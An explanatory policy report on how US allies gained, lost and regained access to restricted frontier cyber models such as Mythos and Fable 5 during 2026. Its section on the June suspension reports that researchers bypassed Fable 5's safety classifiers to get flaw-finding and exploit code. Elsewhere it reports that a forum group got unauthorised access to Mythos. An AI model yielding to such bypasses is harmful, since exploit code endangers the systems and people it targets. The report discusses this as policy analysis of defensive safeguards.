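On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), citing a State Department release, lists the United States and nine partners: Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relied on a Financial Times report, counted only eight partners. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF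 as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

This smaller group within Pax Silica differs greatly from both the Five Eyes and the top group under the 2025 Diffusion rule. Only two of its nine partners, Australia and Britain, belong to the Five Eyes. Five others (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were in the rule's middle group.

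In the new declaration, the signatories say they intend to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The technology includes software, components and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also call for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and propose five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

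The State Department says the San Francisco text gives the coalition a common baseline. The text sets out what kinds of things need protecting and leaves the standards to the working groups or to national law. UKUSA also began with common security rules, but those specified how to store, send and destroy a document.

Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also planned a $50 million system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama, but the grant's public listing showed total funding of $0.

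Some members have made large commitments. The Philippines agreed to an industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, that would cover about 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people protested and that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project. Opponents say it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. When a government offers land and power for a place in the group, the people who live in the affected area may see no benefit from better relations with Washington.

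### Whether membership brings a right to frontier models

The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which it encourages partnership. On access, it states only that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of advances in AI. The passage does not define a trusted partner, set a deadline or specify which models the full stack includes. It also does not commit signatories to telling a partner when they are withholding something, as the UKUSA parties promised to do for methods.

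The San Francisco signatories again mentioned mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but none of their five working groups is specifically about access to models. The clearest privilege offered so far is for freight. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described a platform that would give trusted partners faster, pre-approved processing of AI goods, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

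The bargain does not tie what a member receives to what it contributes, though a member could reasonably argue that its contribution should earn it more than this. South Korean memory chips, for example, go into the machines that train American models, and the United States would struggle to replace them. Helberg has shown little sign of wanting to give up Washington's discretion. Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, reported that in July 2026 Helberg defended the brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

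## Restricted cyber models in spring 2026: which allies got them

The Pax Silica declaration does not specify which models its members will get. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide who would get models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, without a government list of trusted countries. Anthropic chose users mainly by the software they looked after, and OpenAI by whether they could prove who they were. Nationality still mattered, because most of the first users were American and the White House objected when Anthropic tried to add more users.

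### Anthropic's small circle and OpenAI's vetting

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Outsiders could use it only for defensive work, through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Press reports often put the total at about 40, while Anthropic later said roughly 50. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage.

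Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because its skills would help attackers as well as defenders. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write the code to exploit them without human help. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to use that time to patch. Some critics thought the restriction was a marketing ploy, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*.

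Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test does not include nationality, but it favours the United States because US companies write much of the world's most widely used software. A small country's national cyber agency would struggle to pass it.

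OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer requests for sensitive security work, a week after the Mythos announcement. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes a plan to vet thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with more powerful tools for those who passed stricter checks. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but OpenAI at first offered the model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and not to US government agencies.

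Within days, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber staff in Washington and began briefing the other Five Eyes governments to vet them and sign them up, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Government applicants in the United States went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI used the intelligence alliance as a ready-made list of trustworthy customers. It is unclear which of the other four governments completed the vetting, or when.

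### The White House objection

American agencies had trouble getting Mythos too. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards on military use. In mid-April other agencies were still asking whether they could use Mythos, and the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA was testing the model by about 21 April despite the Pentagon's label.

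At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported an administration official's concerns that the model might be misused and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The worry about misuse had some basis, since a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic rejected the concern about computing power, telling Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint".

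Anthropic did not announce a wider rollout until 2 June, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that day that Anthropic was private in principle, though the government was "taking a leading role". An ally that wanted Mythos had to persuade both Anthropic and the US government, and neither had published criteria for granting a country access.

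### Who got Mythos, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Mythos model in April and was its only known user outside the United States until shortly before June, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*.

British banks fared much worse than the institute. On 16 April Anthropic's head for the region said they would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told Bloomberg TV that this hadn't happened. He said Anthropic was willing but the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Reuters. In mid-July very few banks in Britain had access, mostly the local operations of American lenders, and the big British banks still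 had no date, according to a report carried by Euronext.

Australia, Canada and New Zealand did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model until June. Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies in the weeks after the launch without giving them the model. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and the Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the inclusion of Australia's government and private companies, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. This was eight weeks after the launch, which is the two-month delay that the United States Studies Centre complained of. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed the same day that his government had access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says*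 (2026) reported. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also got the model in this round, according to B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore*.

In all three countries, the government body that got Mythos was the national signals intelligence agency or its cyber arm. These agencies exchange intercepts with the NSA every day, but they got access to the model about six weeks after the NSA began using it.

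Japan got access in the same round through its finance ministry. Katayama met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 12 May, and he told her access would take about two weeks, but it took three. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Mythos went to the Japanese government and some financial institutions, which she would not name. The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) had earlier cited an unnamed source who said that Japan's three largest banks would get it. If they did, they got it before the big British banks.

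Katayama also supposed that the Americans had found it difficult to coordinate over classified information, defence and an earlier disclosure about Five Eyes access. She did not explain the disclosure. Her remark suggests that officials had at least discussed Five Eyes access separately, but Japan did not have to wait for the five countries to finish first.

Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. A person familiar with the matter named 14 to the Financial Times, which also reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were included.

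| Recipient | Access to Mythos | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | By about 21 April | Press reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | April | Confirmed, since it assessed the model |
| Big British banks | Still none in mid-July | Press reports |
| Australia, Canada and New Zealand | June | Confirmed by each government |
| Japanese government and some financial institutions | June | Confirmed by the minister, who did not name the institutions |
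| Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom in South Korea | June | Named by the Financial Times |
| Organisations in Belgium, France, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland | June | One unnamed source for the countries |
| NATO | June | Unnamed sources |
| ENISA | Offered around 1 June, testing by 10 September | Confirmed by the European Commission |

The June dates are announcement dates. Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access, so some probably started later. A country may also be on the list only because one of its companies got the model.

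OpenAI's April briefings followed Five Eyes membership, but Anthropic included only the United States and Britain at first. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, on the same day as Japan, India and much of western Europe. Twelve of the 14 countries on the Financial Times' list were in the top group of the 2025 Diffusion rule, and the other two, India and Switzerland, were in the middle group. Poland, which had protested its exclusion from the top group, was also missing from the list, though the list may be incomplete.

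The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint public warning about frontier AI on 23 June. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) says such models can find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. By then, the United States had suspended its four partners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, but it reversed the suspension a week later.

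### Complaints from Brussels and the Eurogroup

The Eurogroup, made up of the euro countries' finance ministers, discussed Mythos in Brussels on 4 May, when no EU government had it. Spain's minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said Europe needed to ensure that its companies could access such models and protect themselves (The Star, *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*, 2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's abilities and risks. He wanted European companies to be able to test their own systems with it (The Star, *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*, 2026).

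Germany's central bank had already urged the EU to demand access. It argued that banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker with Mythos unless they had it too, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The ministers also worried that European companies would fall behind American ones. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY had followed JPMorganChase into the programme, while eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, according to S&P Global.

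The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined because of the short notice. Some of those who attended were less alarmed than the finance ministers. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already successfully patching their software with less sophisticated models, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Switzerland's financial regulator had warned in April that immediate, broad access could put Swiss banks at risk because they might find more flaws than their security teams could handle.

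OpenAI took advantage of the delay by offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cyber authorities and EU bodies on 11 May, four days after releasing it to a limited group of vetted defenders. The Commission said its talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage", according to Quartz (2026). European companies including Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were already using the ordinary GPT-5.5. The offer gave Brussels an alternative to Mythos, although both suppliers were subject to the US government.

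The Commission's spokesman also said that once the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. The Act lets regulators examine a model for risks, but it does not entitle a Spanish bank to use the model on its own software, which was what the finance ministers wanted.

### What the excluded missed

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, two skills that the public debate often conflated. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, a line of code that lets too much data into a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out exactly what data to send so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's commands.

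Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was also paying for extensive searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools,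 Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Its main advantage in this work was probably saving people time. A model that can write a working exploit can show that a suspected flaw is real and how much harm it could do. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. People still had to check the results. The company's false alarm rate with Mythos and two other models was about 30%, though it fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

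An excluded ally's protection therefore depended largely on whose software it needed to protect. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after one Mythos evaluation, and anyone in Germany or Poland who installed the update got those fixes. But no partner was going to search a European bank's own code. Outsiders also could not see the flaws that still had no fix. For many of these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which it could later use to prove what it had known but which did not help defenders in the meantime.

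GPT-5.5-Cyber would have made up for much of this. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* suggested that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could with Mythos. If Epoch AI is right, that was too optimistic, because some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The remaining gap was mostly in exploiting vulnerabilities, which matters more to an attacker than to a bank looking for flaws in its own systems. The EU probably lost more from the five-week wait between the Mythos announcement and OpenAI's offer.

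Early access also loses value quickly. In June, Anthropic forecast that a head start would last 6 to 12 months. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that advances in models anyone could download had already made the debate over who should have Mythos irrelevant. On either view, an ally that waited two months lost a substantial part of the advantage. Anthropic also thought that checking and patching flaws was by then harder than finding them, so a country with few security engineers could have fallen behind even if it had received the model on the first day.

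American agencies tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. A seven-month lead in exploitation would be valuable for espionage. Project Glasswing was for defensive work, so the allies who joined in June were probably not free to use Mythos for spying.

### ENISA's access in September

Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to ask for Mythos. Within days Anthropic offered it to ENISA, which said the conditions were "still being agreed", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. One issue was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European staff used the model, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported.

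The talks lasted more than three months. The American suspension in June interrupted them for less than three weeks, but Washington then initially approved only American organisations to use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in mid-July that it had begun to offer the model abroad. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5.

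OpenAI provided access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had the model within about a week, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. The same American government had authority over both companies, so Washington cannot have been solely responsible for the Mythos delay. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May calling for access, and the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect in August. The Commission has not said whether the letter or the new powers made a difference.

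ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said Britain's AI Security Institute did not have it either. If that is correct, being first in April did not entitle Britain to the next version.

### Whether wider access settled the complaints

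The June expansion met some of the finance ministers' demands. It included Euroclear and Swift, two companies based in Belgium that much of Europe's financial system relies on to settle trades and send payment instructions. The Financial Times listed seven EU countries, which left 20 without a reported recipient. ENISA could test the model, but it does not run the software of national governments or banks, so they still had reason to want their own access.

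Europeans kept looking for alternatives even after they belatedly got the model. The French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral had started developing a European model for the same purpose during the standoff. In July the European Commission promised in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to help European organisations get advanced cyber tools and to build up the EU's capacity to evaluate models before release. The Commission and ENISA are also drawing up a plan for structured access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposed a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes, since access granted one month could disappear the next.

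Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she was going to the July NATO summit in Ankara partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced membership of Project Glasswing with three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the tier that fits their work. Existing members moved to one of these tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The new system is similar to the one OpenAI started with in April. A European bank can now apply directly, where it previously needed a finance minister to lobby for it, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

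## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access

In the spring of 2026, America's allies had to wait for access to Anthropic's restricted cyber model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which allies could already use. It made no exemption for citizens of the other Five Eyes countries. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but a separate presidential order from earlier that month still gives the US government first access to new models.

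### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to more than 15 countries. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are covered, based on tests of their hacking abilities against a classified threshold.

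A participating developer first asks the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access to protect critical infrastructure. The White House had reportedly planned to ask for 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

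The order does not mention allies. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A foreign government could take part only as a trusted partner, and the order does not specify whether foreign governments qualify. An ally could not enforce the order in court, because it creates no rights against the United States.

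Trump's order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licences for releasing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence on two models under a different law.

### Fable 5 and the directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because Anthropic had vetted its users.

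American officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, a person close to the company told Reuters, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested its safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon raised its concerns with the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously.

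At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, the company would need a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

This wording restricted access by nationality and by location. A Canadian programmer in Seattle lost access because of her nationality, and an American in Toronto apparently lost it because of where he was. NSA databases can show a British analyst the material marked for release to Britain and hide the rest. Lutnick's letter put all foreigners in one category, so a British intelligence officer faced the same restrictions as a Russian one.

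### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

Americans in the United States did not need a licence, but they lost access too. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, and the directive took effect immediately. Many of its customers were companies with foreign staff, and the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

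Customers abroad could still use Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8. It is less clear what happened to Mythos Preview, the older model that Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies had received ten days earlier. Anthropic's statement names only the two new models, but Lutnick's letter refers more generally to "the Mythos or Fable models".

An exemption for the Five Eyes would have run into the same practical problem. Anthropic would have had to distinguish New Zealanders from South Africans among the employees of every business customer. An intelligence agency knows the nationality of the people it clears, but a company selling subscriptions usually doesn't know the nationality of its users. A government that wants to give some allies better access than others would find it much easier to list approved organisations than approved nationalities.

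### The security case

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with an account might get some of the same abilities.

This helps to explain why the ban covered allies. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account in London or use one belonging to a British company, so exempting Britain would have left Russia a way to get access. The officer could do the same in Chicago, however, and the directive did not require Americans to give up access. Anthropic closed that gap unintentionally, because it could not check users' nationality.

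The government also had little time to act if the flaw was as serious as it feared. A provider can shut off a hosted model in an evening and restore it later, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. On this view, a short suspension was a reasonable precaution while officials examined the evidence.

But the evidence seems to have been thin. Lutnick named the general risk in his letter without giving the facts behind it, and Anthropic said the government had described the bypass to it only verbally. When Anthropic later tested the technique on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code for the single exploit. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did not deny Chinese intelligence anything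 that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique, so someone might have found a more dangerous one. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, supported the company in an open letter on 14 June and asked the government to lift the restrictions.

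The bypass was also an odd reason to suspend Mythos 5, because it concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos users were vetted defenders who already had access to the abilities those safeguards were meant to block. The government seems to have eventually accepted this distinction, since it allowed Mythos 5 back first.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, from a 2018 law, allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows it to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The firm says the department had never used the second power to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

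The department also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it. The 2025 Diffusion rule had restricted model weights but not hosted access.

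One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive. It used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 law. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls bureau, told another House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

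The dispute matters to allies because most of their access is hosted. If the department's reading of the law is right, it can end foreign use of any American model it considers dangerous by sending the developer a letter. If the critics are right, the department would need either a new law from Congress or the developer's cooperation. Cooperation would probably not be hard to get, as OpenAI showed two weeks later.

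### The British request and the G7 talks

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House to restore access for British nationals and companies, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than for one country.

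An administration official told the New York Post that an exemption for any country, even a member of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, would be "completely illogical". The remark appears in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of the newspaper's story. The official's position makes sense if the government saw the problem as a faulty product, because fixing the safeguards would make exemptions unnecessary. It also means that decades of intelligence sharing with Britain had no effect on this decision.

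The G7 leaders met that week at Evian, in France. On the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that they considered giving the models to selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

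The G7 summit produced no agreement on access. An agreement could have given France and Italy better access than Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes but not the G7. RUSI says that European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the summit. The talks with Lutnick seem to have been separate and informal. After the summit, though, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

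The European Commission also had to negotiate with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes. It had just spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos, but the directive cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency from both new models.

### American organisations first

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex. The list had more than 100 organisations, including many Fortune 500 companies, a source told Reuters (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). All were based in the United States, and some were federal agencies.

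The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, so approved organisations did not have to check their employees' nationality. A British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not. The government could have added GCHQ or the Australian Signals Directorate to the list without giving access to the general public of either country, but it did not.

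Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day and, at the government's request, limited them to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. No foreign government is known to have been among the partners. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards wider release and, according to Axios, said such government reviews were not sustainable.

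Washington did not need a directive this time. An excluded ally would have found OpenAI's decision harder to challenge than Lutnick's, because there was no legal order to contest and the company could say it had chosen a cautious launch.

### What came back on 30 June

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was available only to the American organisations approved on 26 June. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to other partners, including those abroad. Some reports treated Anthropic's shorter announcement of 1 July, that access to both models "is now restored", as a full return to the position before the ban.

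| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations |
| Mid-July | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with Anthropic starting to offer it abroad |

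So allies waited at least two more weeks for Mythos 5 after the legal restriction ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the Australian Signals Directorate, but it chose to coordinate with Washington first, and after the suspension it had good reason to. Allies could therefore infer little from the formal end of export controls about when they would get the restricted model.

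### What Anthropic offered in return

According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconveniences American and foreign users alike.

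Anthropic said it would give American agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help. It would also tell them quickly about serious bypasses and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. It wanted to work with the government and other developers on a common security standard. These promises, made only to the US government, give it a closer view of future models, and its allies have no similar claim on the company.

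The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score bypasses. Its draft uses four criteria: how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work.

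An agreed score could help allies if governments used it to decide when to suspend a model, because a foreign customer could then predict that a minor bypass would not end its access. But the scheme is for companies, and the US government has not promised to follow it.

### Damage to trust

In 1985 the United States reduced intelligence sharing with New Zealand over its nuclear policy. The allies had done nothing to provoke the June 2026 cut-off and could not end it by changing their behaviour. They had to wait for the US government to settle a dispute with an American company.

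The company already had a poor relationship with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Chatham House treats the directive as part of this wider quarrel and argues that such volatility is bad for security. It adds that the ban also cut off foreign AI safety institutes, which weakened the evidence governments would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash. It is especially hard to see how cutting off the institutes made Americans safer, since they look for the kind of flaw that had worried Lutnick.

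RUSI expects the episode to push countries towards their own models or open-weight ones, including Chinese ones. It cites Latam-GPT, a Latin American model announced that February, as an example of the desire for alternatives. Latam-GPT and several other regional projects began before the directive, so the worry behind them predates the cut-off, which probably strengthened it. According to The State of AI, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the suspension as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology.

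There is less evidence that allies stopped using American models. ENISA still wanted Mythos 5 after the suspension, and Britain, Australia and Japan joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. Allies had few alternatives of the same quality, so they could lose trust in the supplier and still buy from it. The suspension is more likely to affect long-term investments, such as rebuilding a tax system around one company's model, where 18 days without service would be expensive.

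American technology companies had anticipated this problem. In 2025 Microsoft promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. Such a promise has some value against a long ban, but it would have done little in June, because customers lost both models within hours and the controls would probably have ended before a court case did.

### The August framework and the trusted partners

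The agencies' 60-day deadline was 1 August. The framework dates from that month, but the government has not published it, so outsiders know its purpose mainly from the June order. They do not know how dangerous a model must be for the framework to cover it, or how the government and developers choose trusted partners.

If a developer had a covered model ready on 1 March and participated fully, American agencies could examine it until the end of the month. Trusted partners would then get it in April, and everyone else in May. A British power company that was not a trusted partner would start checking its software two months after the NSA and a month after an approved American power company. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the real gap could be much shorter or longer.

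Allies would get some of the benefit sooner. The order also created a clearing house, led by the Treasury with the NSA and other agencies, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A British company could install the same patches as an American one for software they both use, but it would get less help with software that only it uses. The NSA also has another use for early access to a model, since Anthropic engineers have reportedly helped it use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

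No public list shows who the trusted partners are or whether they include any foreign government. The diplomats at Evian thought countries might qualify. But the order's stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure as part of an "America First" effort, and the only large group the government is known to have approved, in June, was entirely American.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September shows that Washington does not object to foreign public bodies using such models. But ENISA got both after their first release, so neither is an example of a foreign government receiving a model during the early stage reserved for trusted partners. Anthropic switched to open applications in October but left the US government's 30-day head start in place.

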